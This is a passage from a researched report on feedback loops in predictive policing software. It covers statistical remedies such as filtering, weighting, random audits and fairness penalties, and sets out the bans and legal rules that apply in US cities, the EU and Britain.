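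Suppose two identical areas, A and B, get 90% and 10% of the patrols, and each visit has a 10% chance of turning up an incident. In 1,000 visits, officers discover on average 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. To correct for the uneven patrols, the force keeps 10% of A's records and 90% of B's, which leaves nine from each.

The filter works for any split. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two areas' shares of patrols, and let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the chances that a visit leads to a discovery. The expected number of records kept per visit is

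$$\text{from A: } a\,\lambda_A\,b \qquad\qquad \text{from B: } b\,\lambda_B\,a$$

Both expressions contain $ab$, so the new records are in the ratio $\lambda_A$ to $\lambda_B$ however the force divides its patrols. If B's discovery rate is 11% instead of 10%, the force keeps 9.9 records from B and 9 from A. B's share is then 52.4%, which is correct. Under the unfiltered urn model, the force would eventually send every patrol to B.

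The filter is a variant of Horvitz-Thompson weighting, which statisticians have used since the 1950s for surveys in which some people are more likely than others to be selected. The method weights each answer in inverse proportion to that person's chance of selection. For patrols, the force would divide each area's discoveries by the area's chance of a visit. If that chance is 0.9 for area A and 0.1 for area B, A's 90 discoveries and B's 10 both become 100. This gives the same ratio as the filter without discarding any records. It also extends easily to more than two areas, because each area's weight depends only on its own chance of a visit.

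Residents' reports don't depend on patrols, so the force can filter only the discovered incidents. Ensign and colleagues also describe giving extra weight to reports from whichever area had no patrol that day. This can replace the filter, but using both would overcorrect slightly. With equal weights on reported and discovered incidents, the first Oakland region would end up with about 55% of patrols instead of the correct 56.7%.

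### How the filter performed

Ensign and colleagues tested the filter on the urn model with Oakland's numbers, in 1,000 runs of 1,000 days each. The split of patrols moved towards the correct value for both pairs of regions, including the pair in which one region started with 609 recorded incidents and the other with 7.

They then tried the filter on PredPol's published model. On each simulated day, the program used the previous 180 days of records to forecast crime in two regions, and the patrol went to one region, chosen at random with probability proportional to its forecast. They simulated one year 300 times. With the filter, the forecasts fluctuated around the correct split, whereas without it they varied wildly between runs and did not settle there. Adding residents' reports did not make the unfiltered program reliable, but filtering the discovered incidents in this version also brought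 the forecasts close to the correct values.

A police force could use this method with a commercial product whose code is secret, because the filter changes only the records the program receives.

The corrected forecasts were still noisy, which Ensign and colleagues attribute partly to a weakness of PredPol itself. But the filter also discards more records as patrols become more uneven, which makes the correction less precise. In the 90/10 example, the force discards 82 of its 100 records, and with a 99/1 split between equal areas it would discard 98%.

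Horvitz-Thompson weighting keeps every record but has a similar problem. Each of B's ten discoveries counts as ten incidents, so three more or fewer discoveries by chance would change the estimate for B by 30%. In a city with thousands of cells, a cell might have a one in 1,000 chance of a visit, and a single discovery there would count as 1,000 incidents. Ensign and colleagues expect technical difficulties with probabilities this small.

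### Where the filter fails

If a force sends patrols only to the top-ranked cells, the chance of a visit is 100% in those cells and zero everywhere else. The filter would then discard every discovered incident, and the unvisited cells would have no discovered incidents to weight. To use either method, the force would first have to make its deployments partly random. It would also need accurate logs of where officers went, which the Los Angeles police did not have.

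Even with perfect logs, the filter can recover only the rate at which visits lead to discoveries. Suppose A and B have equal crime, but incidents are easier to see in A, so 20% of visits there lead to a discovery, compared with 10% in B. If 1,000 visits are split 90/10, officers make 180 discoveries in A and 10 in B, and the force keeps 18 and 9 after filtering. A ends up with two-thirds of the patrols, which is less than the 100% it would get without the filter but more than the half that equal crime would justify.

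The filter also does not correct for differences in how readily residents report crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their remedies may not work if discovered or reported incidents do not reflect true crime rates.

### Learning from incomplete counts

Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, took a different approach to censored feedback. In their main model, a force divides a fixed number of officers among districts each day. Each officer can catch one offender and never wastes time on anyone else. If a district has $v$ officers and $c$ offences, the number of discoveries is

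$$\min(v, c)$$

If each officer can discover at most one offence, ten officers in a district with seven offences will discover all seven. The force can tell that it has found them all because three officers found none. If the district has 15 offences, the officers will discover ten, and the force will learn only that there were at least ten.

The goal is for offenders to face about the same risk of arrest in every district. Elzayn and colleagues define a district's discovery probability as the average share of its offences that officers discover, $\mathbb{E}[\min(v,c)/c]$. An allocation is $\alpha$-fair if no two districts' probabilities differ by more than $\alpha$, so $\alpha = 0.05$ allows a gap of up to five percentage points.

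Ensign and colleagues wanted patrols in proportion to crime, which can also result in officers discovering the same share of offences in each district. For example, if district A has ten offences every day, district B has five, and each officer discovers one a day, then sending four officers to A and two to B meets both goals, since officers discover 40% of offences in each district.

The goals diverge if officers can't tell who is an offender. Elzayn and colleagues also consider police who stop residents at random, so an offender's risk of being stopped is the number of stops in the district divided by its number of residents. Suppose districts A and B each have 10,000 residents, with 200 offenders in A and 100 in B, and the police make 300 stops. The proportional rule assigns 200 stops to A and 100 to B, so offenders face a 2% risk in A and 1% in B. Equal risk requires 150 stops in each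 district, regardless of how much crime there is.

Real policing falls somewhere between these extremes, so a force can't tell which allocation is fair without knowing how well its officers identify offenders. Elzayn and colleagues call their definition minimal because it doesn't limit how police treat innocent people.

### Why some assumptions about crime are necessary

Elzayn and colleagues proved that learning a fair allocation can require impractically large police deployments if nothing is assumed about how crime varies from day to day. For example, a district of 1,000 people might have one of two crime patterns. The patterns are identical on ordinary days, but on rare days one produces just under 500 offences and the other produces 1,000. The police can't tell which pattern the district has unless they have about 500 officers there on one of those rare days.

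To guarantee a fair result for every possible pattern, a method must repeatedly send each district at least half as many officers as it has residents. No method can do this in almost any city, because the largest district has more than twice as many residents as the force has officers.

However, the theorem applies only to nearly perfect equality. If the largest district has 50,000 residents, the theorem covers only tolerances $\alpha$ below 0.001 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out a guarantee with a tolerance of, say, five points.

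The problem becomes much easier if daily crime follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events that happen at a steady average rate, because the average is then the only unknown. Ten officers will all discover an offence on 54% of days if their district averages ten offences a day, and on 76% of days if it averages 12. The force can therefore estimate the average from how often every officer discovers an offence, even though it never sees the full count on those days.

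Elzayn and colleagues use this in a greedy algorithm, which always chooses the allocation that looks best at the time. It starts by dividing officers equally. Each day it finds the averages that best explain all the discoveries so far, calculates the best fair allocation for those averages, and deploys officers to match. If the calculation leaves a district with no officers, the algorithm repeats the previous day's allocation, since it would otherwise learn nothing more about that district. Elzayn and colleagues proved that the estimates approach the true averages and the allocation approaches the best fair one.

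### Results on Philadelphia's crime records

Elzayn and colleagues tested the algorithm on crimes reported in 21 Philadelphia police districts between 2006 and 2016. The city averaged 564 incidents a day, with 43.5 in one district and 11.35 in another. A Poisson distribution fitted each district's daily counts well.

In a run with 500 officers and a tolerance of five percentage points, the allocation settled well before the end of the 2,000 simulated days. The algorithm still underestimated crime in every district, but it did so consistently. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.9975 with the true averages, so the districts' relative crime levels were nearly right. Results were worse with fewer officers, because the algorithm received the full count less often.

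Requiring fairness did little to reduce the number of crimes discovered in these tests. A force of 50 officers could discover as many crimes as it would without a fairness rule if it accepted a gap of ten percentage points between districts, while a force of 400 needed to accept a gap of only four points.

The algorithm was tested under favourable conditions. The tests assumed that reported crimes were all the crimes that occurred, that each officer discovered a crime whenever one was available, and that crime rates did not depend on how many officers a district received. Elzayn and colleagues note that real deployments can change crime, which would shift the averages the algorithm is trying to estimate.

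A force starting with censored data would also struggle to check the Poisson assumption. It would know how often all its officers were busy, but not by how much offences outnumbered officers on those days.

### Visiting some places at random

An agency can send some staff to randomly chosen places instead of inferring what it missed. The choice of places doesn't depend on the forecast or past records, so the average result of many visits is an unbiased estimate of what a visit to a typical place would find. Places can have different chances of selection, as long as the agency knows each one's chance and weights the results accordingly.

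Relatively few random visits can expose large errors. By the usual statistical standards, a force would need about 200 random visits to each of two areas to distinguish a discovery rate of 10% from one of 20%. It would need about 15,000 visits to each to distinguish 10% from 11%, the difference that sent every patrol to one area in the urn model.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used random checks on a large scale for years. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the agency randomly selects about 15,000 tax returns a year for research audits, which examine almost every line. The IRS divides taxpayers into classes based on income and tax credits, then draws a random sample from each class. It uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationally, which it put at $441 billion.

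The IRS also uses the research audits to build a scoring model that helps select returns for ordinary audits. It doesn't feed the results of ordinary audits back into the model, which prevents a feedback loop. A police force that did the same would forecast crime using only data from randomly assigned patrols.

Critics say the random audits burden honest taxpayers and fail to target known problems. The agency has been conducting fewer research audits and faces pressure to cut them further.

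### What random tax audits cost

Henderson and colleagues, who included IRS staff, tested whether one method of selecting tax returns to audit could both recover unpaid tax and estimate how much there was. They used research audits from 2006 to 2014 with known results. Each method they tested selected 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later.

| How the method chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Audits that found less than $200 | Bias in estimated average | Variation between runs |
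|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predicted amounts, with some random choices | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |

Choosing tax returns for audit entirely at random found less than a third as much money as choosing those with the highest predicted amounts. But choosing a small share at random reduced revenue by only about 5%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable, and cut the bias by more than half. Henderson and colleagues say that a random share as small as 10% can have this effect.

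Adaptive bin sampling groups tax returns by predicted risk, picks a group with a probability that rises with its average risk, and then picks a return at random from that group. Every return therefore has a known chance of selection, so Horvitz-Thompson weighting can give an unbiased estimate for all taxpayers.

An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate in a given year. The weighted estimates varied by about 31% between runs (last column), so a single estimate would often be further from the truth than the biased one based on the highest predicted amounts. Henderson and colleagues still consider biased methods unacceptable for many public uses. An agency worried about feedback loops has a further reason to prefer noise to bias, because random errors tend to cancel out over the years, while a consistent error can keep sending staff to the wrong place.

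The method without deliberate exploration also found the most unpaid tax, though the theory of feedback loops might suggest otherwise. Henderson and colleagues think it explored by accident, because its predictions were imperfect and the pool of taxpayers changed each year. They warn that such accidental exploration may not be enough in a larger population.

### Random checks at customs

Exploration made a much greater difference in one of the countries studied in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020). The paper used import records from three African countries where customs officers had inspected nearly everything, so the records showed which shipments were fraudulent, including those a simulated program would not have selected.

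The program started with a month of data and gradually reduced inspections to 10% of shipments. It retrained every week on the shipments it had chosen. Kim and colleagues compared a version that always chose the most suspicious shipments with one that made a tenth of its choices at random. The table shows the extra duty each version collected towards the end of the simulation, as a share of the maximum possible with the same number of inspections.

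| Country | Most suspicious only | 90% most suspicious, 10% random | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 59.6% | 61.5% | 7.9% |
| N | 83.2% | 84.0% | 10.0% |
| T | 15.6% | 56.7% | 11.1% |

In country T, the program without random checks ended up little better than random selection. Kim and colleagues attribute this to changes in trade. For example, a new country became the main source of one group of goods from 2017. A program that inspects only what already looks suspicious has little chance to learn about new kinds of fraud.

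Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the random checks with checks of shipments that differed from one another and for which the program's predictions were uncertain. The gains were small, at most one percentage point in country T, and some versions did slightly worse than random checks in the other two countries. Random checks may therefore be good enough for an agency that wants to start exploring.

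According to Kim and colleagues, many customs offices already choose some of their inspections at random. A Korea Customs Service presentation published by APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, lists random selection alongside artificial intelligence and fixed rules in the agency's risk management system.

*Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Brazil, which in 2003 began choosing local governments for anti-corruption audits entirely at random. Later research found that a predictive model would have caught nearly twice as much corruption. But random audits also provide the kind of data that researchers need to build and test such a model.

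### Patrols are harder to randomise than audits

A more recent paper, *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), recommends that insurers choose claims to investigate at random, with each claim's probability of selection proportional to its predicted chance of fraud. This spreads exploration across all of an insurer's investigations, whereas the usual practice of investigating the most suspicious claims can teach the insurer the wrong signs of fraud. If a model gives one claim a 30% chance of fraud and nine others 10% each, an insurer investigating one of the ten would pick the first claim 25% of the time and each of the others about 8.3% of the time.

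This resembles the proportional rule that led to runaway feedback in the urn model, but the insurer's model estimates the share of investigated claims that are fraudulent. If the insurer investigates twice as many claims of one type, it will probably find twice as many frauds, but that share will stay the same. The urn model adds up discoveries without dividing them by the number of visits. A police force that randomises its patrols therefore also has to count them and use the count in its forecast.

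A thorough audit tells a tax agency most of what it wants to know about a return, while officers on patrol see only part of what happens on a street. Random patrols can give an unbiased estimate of what officers discover, but they can't show how many burglaries nobody noticed or reported. If incidents are easier to see in one area, officers on random patrol will record a larger share of them there.

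Random patrols may also lead police to stop people who would otherwise have had no contact with them. A force could reduce such stops by telling officers on these patrols to observe and record, much as Pittsburgh told its officers to avoid strict enforcement. For housing or food inspections, the main drawback of exploration is the time it takes inspectors.

### Leaving out the most distorted records

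The simplest remedy is to exclude drug offences, disorder and other incidents that officers mostly discover themselves, as PredPol advised its customers to do. This weakens the loop, but a force can't do it when planning patrols against offences that hardly anyone reports. It also doesn't correct for any differences between districts in how readily residents report crime. Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate, as in the Bogotá simulations, can reduce the effect of those differences, but only if a survey has measured the rates.

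Using fewer types of crime can make forecasts better or worse. In Semsar and colleagues' Baltimore simulations, PredPol and the one-year map detected a larger share of crimes in most settings when they used aggravated assaults alone instead of all crimes, and their patrols matched the distribution of crime more closely. But using assaults alone also moved PredPol's patrols towards Black neighbourhoods. A force that picked its inputs only for accuracy could therefore unintentionally change which residents got more patrols.

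Removing every discovered incident may not be necessary. Semsar and colleagues describe an experiment by Brantingham that removed or added between 2% and 20% of crime records to imitate officers who downgrade or upgrade offences. Adding records noticeably changed the model's parameters at 10%, while removing them did so only when the share was large. But the experiment did not simulate the patrols that would follow, so a small distortion could still grow over time.

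### Penalising unequal patrols

Some methods change what the forecasting program tries to achieve. A self-exciting model normally chooses the parameters that make past records most likely. In *A Penalized Likelihood Method for Balancing Accuracy and Fairness in Predictive Policing* (2018), Mohler and colleagues subtract a penalty when the resulting patrols would be unequal. The general form is

$$\text{score}(\theta) = \log L(\theta) - \gamma \times \text{inequality}(\theta)$$

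Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L$ measures how well they fit the records, and $\gamma$ sets how heavily inequality is penalized. If $\gamma$ is zero, the program optimizes only the fit. Raising $\gamma$ makes patrols more equal but worsens the fit. The measure of inequality is based on demographic parity, a standard under which patrols reach each racial group in proportion to its share of the population. Mohler and colleagues found that making patrols more equal made forecasts less accurate.

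A penalty can limit a feedback loop without any information about true crime rates, because it stops one group's share of patrols from growing indefinitely. But without that information, the penalty applies whether or not a difference in recorded crime reflects a real one. Suppose two groups of equal size live in separate areas, and 60% of recorded crime is in the first area. Equal patrols would be correct if the true split were 50/50, but would leave the first group with too little protection if it were 70/30.

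The penalty also doesn't prevent a loop within a group. If two neighbourhoods have similar populations, a force can move all its patrols from one to the other without changing any group's share.

Making forecasts fairer does not always make them less accurate. In Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues found no relationship between accuracy and the racial gap in patrols. Forecasts that treated individual neighbourhoods more equally tended to be more accurate, especially when there were more officers. How much a fairness penalty reduces accuracy therefore depends on the city and on which kind of inequality the penalty targets.

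Semsar and colleagues also describe PropFair, a 2023 method that uses a causal model to estimate what would have happened under different patrols. In a test with ten officers and two areas with crime rates of 0.3 and 0.7, it assigned about 4.5 officers to one area and 5.5 to the other, whereas a split in proportion to crime would have been three and seven. PropFair's designers reported that it came closer to their standard of fairness than the urn model did, but its allocation was still far from proportional to crime.

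Other researchers have built similar goals into programs that plan patrol routes by trial and error. One design that Semsar and colleagues describe rewards visits to high-risk roads but reduces the reward for returning to the same road. This encourages exploration but doesn't correct the risk estimates.

A police force could compare these options in a simulation before adopting one. *FairSense* (2025) offers a method for studying how a machine-learning system's fairness changes over time, and uses predictive policing as one of its cases. It measures differences in over-policing between districts and calculates the average and largest increases in those differences during the simulation. As with the earlier simulations, the result would depend on how many extra incidents the researchers assume a patrol discovers.

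### What each remedy requires

The remedies differ in the information they need and in how much practical experience agencies have with them:

| Remedy | What the agency must know | Where it has been in use or on trial |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering or weighting discovered incidents | Who first raised each incident, and each area's chance of a patrol | Weighting in surveys and tax research; the police filter only in simulations |
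| Elzayn and colleagues' algorithm | How crime varies from day to day, and how officers discover it | Simulations with Philadelphia's records |
| Random checks | Each place's or case's chance of selection | US tax audits, customs inspections, Brazilian anti-corruption audits |
| Excluding offences that officers discover | How each type of offence usually enters the records | Police forecasts in Los Angeles and Pittsburgh |
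| Dividing by reporting rates | A reliable reporting rate for each district | Simulations of Bogotá |
| Penalising unequal patrols | Where each group lives, and how much accuracy to give up | Tests on past crime records |

A police force could combine several of these remedies, for example by excluding drug offences, assigning a tenth of its patrols at random, and weighting the remaining discovered incidents according to each area's chance of a visit. The random patrols would give every area some chance of a visit, which the weighting requires. The force would still need a victim survey to correct for differences in reporting.

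None of the practical examples shows how much a remedy weakens a feedback loop in policing. Los Angeles and Pittsburgh left drug offences out of their forecasts, but neither city ran a second forecast that included them to see whether its patrols would have become more concentrated.

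## Bans, legal duties and oversight

Councils, courts and legislatures can impose rules on agencies, which can also adopt technical remedies voluntarily. These rules can cover the records used in a forecast, the forecast itself, the deployment that follows, or who can stop the programme. The best-known rules are bans on predictive policing software, which remove one way of making the forecast. Police in Los Angeles and Pittsburgh, which both dropped such software, have continued to use past crime records to choose where to concentrate patrols.

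### What three cities decided in 2020

On 23 June 2020, Santa Cruz in California became the first American city to ban predictive policing. The vote did not change patrols, because the police had already stopped using PredPol's software. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020), the police began piloting the software in 2011, and a new police chief, Andy Mills, suspended its use in 2017.

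Supporters of the ban had different objections to the system. The mayor, Justin Cummings, argued that biased policing produces biased data (KQED's *Are California Police Departments Quietly Backing Away from Predictive Policing?*). Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, described a feedback loop in which the software sends police back to places they have policed before. Mills said the department had used the software's forecasts "to do purely enforcement" when it could have worked with residents to solve problems.

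Under the *Surveillance technology ordinance* (2020), the council can approve predictive software despite the ban if it finds that the technology meets peer-reviewed research standards, protects civil rights and won't perpetuate bias. PredPol supported the ordinance because it believed its software already met these conditions. The council can make this finding without seeing any patrol logs.

Los Angeles police had dropped PredPol two months before the Santa Cruz vote. In a memo of 15 April 2020 quoted by BuzzFeed News, the police chief, Michel Moore, blamed the city's financial crisis and the pandemic. He put the projected cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group, instead credited years of local organising. The department didn't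 decide whether the software had created a feedback loop, and couldn't easily have done so because its data on how long officers spent in the predicted areas was too vague, as MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime* explains.

Pittsburgh's programme had been paused since December 2019, when the research project behind it ended. In June 2020 the mayor, Bill Peduto, said the city would not restart it, because such programmes could worsen racial inequities (Route Fifty (2020)). That September the council voted 8–0, with one abstention, to require council approval before any city agency acquired or used predictive policing technology. The public safety director can still authorise the technology for up to 90 days in an emergency, according to PublicSource.

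Pittsburgh ended a programme that had better supporting evidence than most. Carnegie Mellon University's *Pittsburgh Crime Hot Spot Project*, written by the programme's developers, reports that serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones. The 34% figure is less certain because it is based on very few crimes.

### Hot spots without the software

In June 2022, a later Pittsburgh mayor announced a plan against gun violence that would use crime data to target the areas where violence was most likely. An assistant police chief said officials were still mapping the city's hot spots and working out how to direct police to them (Koscinski, 2022, *'I'm committed to this'*).

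Pittsburgh's switch to new maps may have made a feedback loop more likely. In the earlier trial, a moving average picked nearly the same chronic hot spots every week, while the neural network spread patrols over far more of the city. If the new maps simply show where past crime was highest, Pittsburgh has replaced the neural network with something close to the moving average.

Los Angeles also replaced its software with maps. *Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department* (Hackman, Medina and colleagues, 2021) describes the policy that followed. Analysts look for hot spots with heat maps or kernel density estimates, and commanders can then redeploy officers to them. The department's main crime figures cover offences such as robbery, burglary and theft, so they exclude most drug and disorder records. But analysts also routinely examine gun and gang offences,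 some of which officers discover themselves.

The same policy created "Neighborhood Engagement Areas", where police and residents are supposed to reduce crime together. Architecture of Surveillance's *Neighborhood Engagement Areas*, a campaigners' account based partly on police records, calls them a rebranding of hot spot policing. It quotes police defining them as places where crime has increased over the past year.

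Choosing places by their increase in crime could weaken a feedback loop. Suppose extra patrols add ten records a month to an area from January onwards. During the first year, the area's count is higher than the year before, so crime appears to be rising. In the second year, both years' figures include the extra records, so the increase disappears. A force that ranked areas by total count would keep sending patrols back, because the total would still include those records.

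Some bans explicitly allow such maps. The City of Sebastopol, also in California, exempts programs used only to map past crime, such as heat maps. But a commander who sends patrols to the darkest patch on a heat map is predicting that next month will be like last month. In the example of the invented force with one patrol and two equal areas, the patrol never left area A even though the force had no forecasting software.

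Other cities use broader definitions. Pittsburgh City Council's draft *Ordinance amending and supplementing the Pittsburgh Code of Ordinances* (2020) covers any software used to predict the locations or frequency of crime, which, read literally, could include a spreadsheet of monthly averages.

A ban on software also doesn't affect the targets that managers set. In Vital City's *The NYPD's Crime-Reduction Strategy*, Michael LiPetri, the New York police's chief of department, describes focusing drug enforcement inside "violence reduction zones". He received a weekly report on the percentage of drug arrests made inside the zones. Shootings in one part of Queens fell from 51 in 2024 to 23 in 2025. If commanders choose the zones by counting shootings, the drug arrests can't influence the next choice, and the fall in shootings would lower the area's priority. But anyone who later uses those arrests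 to map drug crime will find it concentrated in the zones, partly because commanders wanted arrests there.

City councils also use crime counts to direct services. In May 2026, Pittsburgh's council ordered quarterly reports on violent crime by neighbourhood and age, partly to steer prevention money to the places that need it most, according to Hoodline's *Pittsburgh Council Puts Heat On Police For Neighborhood Crime Stats* (2026). Such reports would understate the need for that money in neighbourhoods where victims seldom call the police.

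### A law that names feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that "continue to learn" after release. Developers must eliminate the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must take measures against any loop that remains.

The condition about learning leaves a large gap, because a program can sustain a feedback loop without learning. Suppose a force forecasts crime with fixed weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the last three months' counts, and patrols in area A add ten records every month. The forecast for A is five incidents higher after one month, eight higher after two and ten higher after three. The program hasn't learned in the usual sense, because its weights never change, but ten of the incidents it predicts now result from its own effect on patrols.

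Operation LASER's "Chronic Offenders" lists, which used a fixed points system, had the same feature. A points system that simple might not count as AI under the Act. PredPol's model fits the idea of continued learning better because it re-estimated its parameters from new records.

But PredPol's model would probably fall outside Article 15(4) for another reason. The Act's list of high-risk policing uses mainly covers assessments of people and evidence, and doesn't include forecasts of where crime will happen. A separate entry covers systems that set priorities for dispatching emergency services, including the police. This entry might cover a product that combined emergency calls with patrol planning, but a routine patrol isn't an emergency response.

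No police force has to comply with Article 15(4) yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Once the duty applies, developers may find it hard to tell whether they have met it. They must monitor their systems after release, but the European Commission's *Recital 155* excludes sensitive operational data held by police from this monitoring, and that could well include patrol logs. A developer would then have to reduce the feedback loop without knowing where officers went, which it needs to know to filter or weight the incidents they discovered. The police could filter or weight the incidents themselves,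 but Article 15(4) covers how developers build the system.

### Forecasts of places and forecasts of people

Article 5(1)(d) of the Act also bans AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime based *solely* on profiling that person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain that the ban does not cover all crime prediction. Forecasts of places fall outside it unless police use the location data to profile a person, as the law firm Freshfields also notes.

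A police force may not label a resident a likely burglar solely because of their address, age and nationality, but it may predict burglaries on their street. If that forecast brings more officers to the street, the resident is more likely to be stopped, even though no system has scored anyone individually.

Lists of people that use facts about past offences may also fall outside the ban. The Commission says a system may be lawful if it relies on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity as well as on a profile. Such a system would normally be high-risk, and Article 15(4), the rule on feedback loops, could apply if it kept learning. LASER's lists drew on past violence and gun arrests, so a similar list in Europe might fall outside the ban, and if its scoring was also fixed, the rule on feedback loops might not apply either.

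The Commission recognised that forecasts from historical crime data can reinforce bias, and it cites the FRA report *Bias in algorithms*. In that report's simulations, all the patrols went to one of two equal districts. The simulations dealt with forecasts about places, which the Commission left outside the ban.

The guidelines aren't binding. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and has been enforceable since that August, but it has had little visible effect so far. About a year after the guidelines appeared, regulators had announced no action under any of the Act's prohibitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

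### Britain's plans and its critics

Amnesty International UK wants the government to ban predictive policing systems. The government has instead expanded crime mapping, most recently with its April 2026 plan for knife crime maps.

That plan's risk of a feedback loop will depend on what the maps count. Victims and witnesses report many stabbings, but officers find most illegally carried knives by searching people. If the maps include knives found in searches, more searches in a hot spot will help keep it on the map. Counting only injuries and threats reported by the public would avoid this, but would still miss victims who never call the police.

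The Home Office has also examined what else predicts demand for the police. Its July 2026 review began with 928 papers and kept 62, which contained 1,114 analyses of the link between a predictor and a type of demand. The review identified 49 predictors, including deprivation, unemployment, population change and traffic. Deprivation, for example, was associated with more burglary, robbery and theft.

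Predictors like these could make forecasts depend less on past counts, but they don't remove the bias in police records. Suppose officers have patrolled deprived areas more heavily and recorded more drug offences there. In a regression fitted to those records, deprivation will predict drug crime. Leaving out the lagged count would then spread the bias to new places, because every deprived area would get a high forecast, including ones where officers have rarely been.

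By its own account, the review shows associations and can't establish causes. It rated the evidence for a predictor as good if there were at least seven analyses, fair if there were three to six, and low if there were one or two. These ratings measure how often researchers have studied a predictor, so one with evidence rated good could still be a poor basis for sending patrols.

*Demand Limits on Police AI*, from the British civil liberties group Liberty, covers police AI in general. It calls for binding rules on the data police can use, independent testing of systems before and during use, a regulator that can enforce these standards, and a traceable record of how each system reached its decisions. That record would help explain why a program chose a street, but an auditor looking for a feedback loop would also need to know whether officers went there and what they recorded.

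### Federal money and city rules

The United States has no national law on predictive policing like the EU's. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025. That April, the White House told federal agencies in memo M-25-21 to test and monitor their high-impact AI. The memo doesn't bind the city and county police forces that use most patrol forecasts.

Grants give the federal government more influence over local police forces. The Justice Department's research arm paid seven agencies to develop predictive models in 2009, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, and Los Angeles's LASER program began with nearly $1 million in federal money. At the National Academies workshop, the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson suggested requiring police forces that receive such grants to have plans for evaluation and audits. If LASER's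 grant had required reliable patrol logs, the city's inspector general would have had much better data to review.

Some speakers wanted the software checked before police could buy it. Jens Ludwig, an economist, proposed an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines can be sold. A trial before approval could show whether patrols reduce crime, but it might end before a feedback loop developed. The agency would therefore have to keep checking products after approval, as the FDA does with medicines.

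City councils have mostly relied on bans and approval votes. New Orleans banned predictive policing in December 2020 and Oakland did so the following month. According to EFF, a digital rights group, Oakland's ban is part of a wider law that requires police to get permission for other surveillance technology.

Pittsburgh's draft ordinance would require police seeking approval to tell the council what the software is for, what data it collects, how long they will keep the data and how they will protect civil rights. Such general descriptions may not reveal a problem. In 2020, PredPol's chief executive told KQED that the company never predicted drug crimes, yet its leaked files included predictions of drug-related offences. Carnegie Mellon states that the Pittsburgh model used only emergency calls and crimes with victims, but Fitzpatrick and colleagues list public drunkenness and disorderly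 conduct among the inputs to one of the trial's forecasts.

An independent study of the data can be enough to end a programme. Police in Hagerstown, Maryland, cancelled their $15,000-a-year forecasting software in 2018 after commissioning a study of it. NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out* reports that the study found the software ineffective and its predictions distorted by crimes reported at a police station.

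### Which rules would produce the evidence

To detect a feedback loop, an auditor needs to know where officers went and who first raised each incident. The audits also have to be repeated, because a loop can develop slowly. Most of the rules and proposals would provide only part of this:

| Rule or proposal | Logs of where officers went | Records split by source | Repeated audits |
|---|---|---|---|
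| Santa Cruz ordinance | No | No | No |
| Pittsburgh draft ordinance | No | No | No |
| Los Angeles police guide | Yes | Partly, through separate data on calls | By the department itself |
| EU Article 15(4) | No | No | No |
| Liberty's demands | Not specifically | Possibly, through rules on data | Yes, by independent testers |
| Ferguson's proposals | Not specifically | Yes, in order to exclude discovered incidents | Yes |

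Other parts of the EU's Act require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but these record the software's operation, not where officers went afterwards. Los Angeles comes closest to recording deployment. According to Hackman and colleagues, its police track officers' locations during the day and keep the data for later evaluation. But Sarah Brayne, a sociologist at the National Academies workshop, said that the data police collect could help measure the costs of policing only if independent researchers or oversight agencies had access to it.

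The lack of records also makes it harder for residents to stop a programme. In Santa Cruz, someone harmed by a violation can ask a court to enforce the ordinance after giving the city written notice and 90 days to correct the problem. But a resident who suspects that police are using a forecast would have trouble proving it without patrol logs or access to the software.

A council could decide in advance how it will respond to an audit's results. Suppose a force has 20 hot spots, and an auditor reruns the forecast without the incidents that officers discovered themselves. If 18 of the 20 are still on the list, those incidents have little effect on the forecast. If only 11 remain, the council could suspend extra patrols in the other nine until a victim survey shows whether they are needed. The council would need a separate threshold for each type of crime, because this test would remove nearly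 all the data from a forecast of drug offences.

### Oversight or abolition

People who want to keep forecasts usually compare them with the alternative. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor, pointed out at the workshop that policing has always involved much human judgement. PredPol's chief executive argued similarly after the Santa Cruz vote that officers without guidance rely on intuition, which can also be biased. The R Street Institute describes place-based forecasting, at its most transparent, as a natural extension of hot spots policing, which strong evidence supports. It favours careful use, with testing and safeguards.

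Ferguson, who has criticised these systems for years, sees no problem with identifying places at risk but objects to how the police respond. The data scientist Renée Cummings gave the example of a forecast that leads a city to install street lights or clean up a park, which carries little risk compared with one that leads to unlawful searches.

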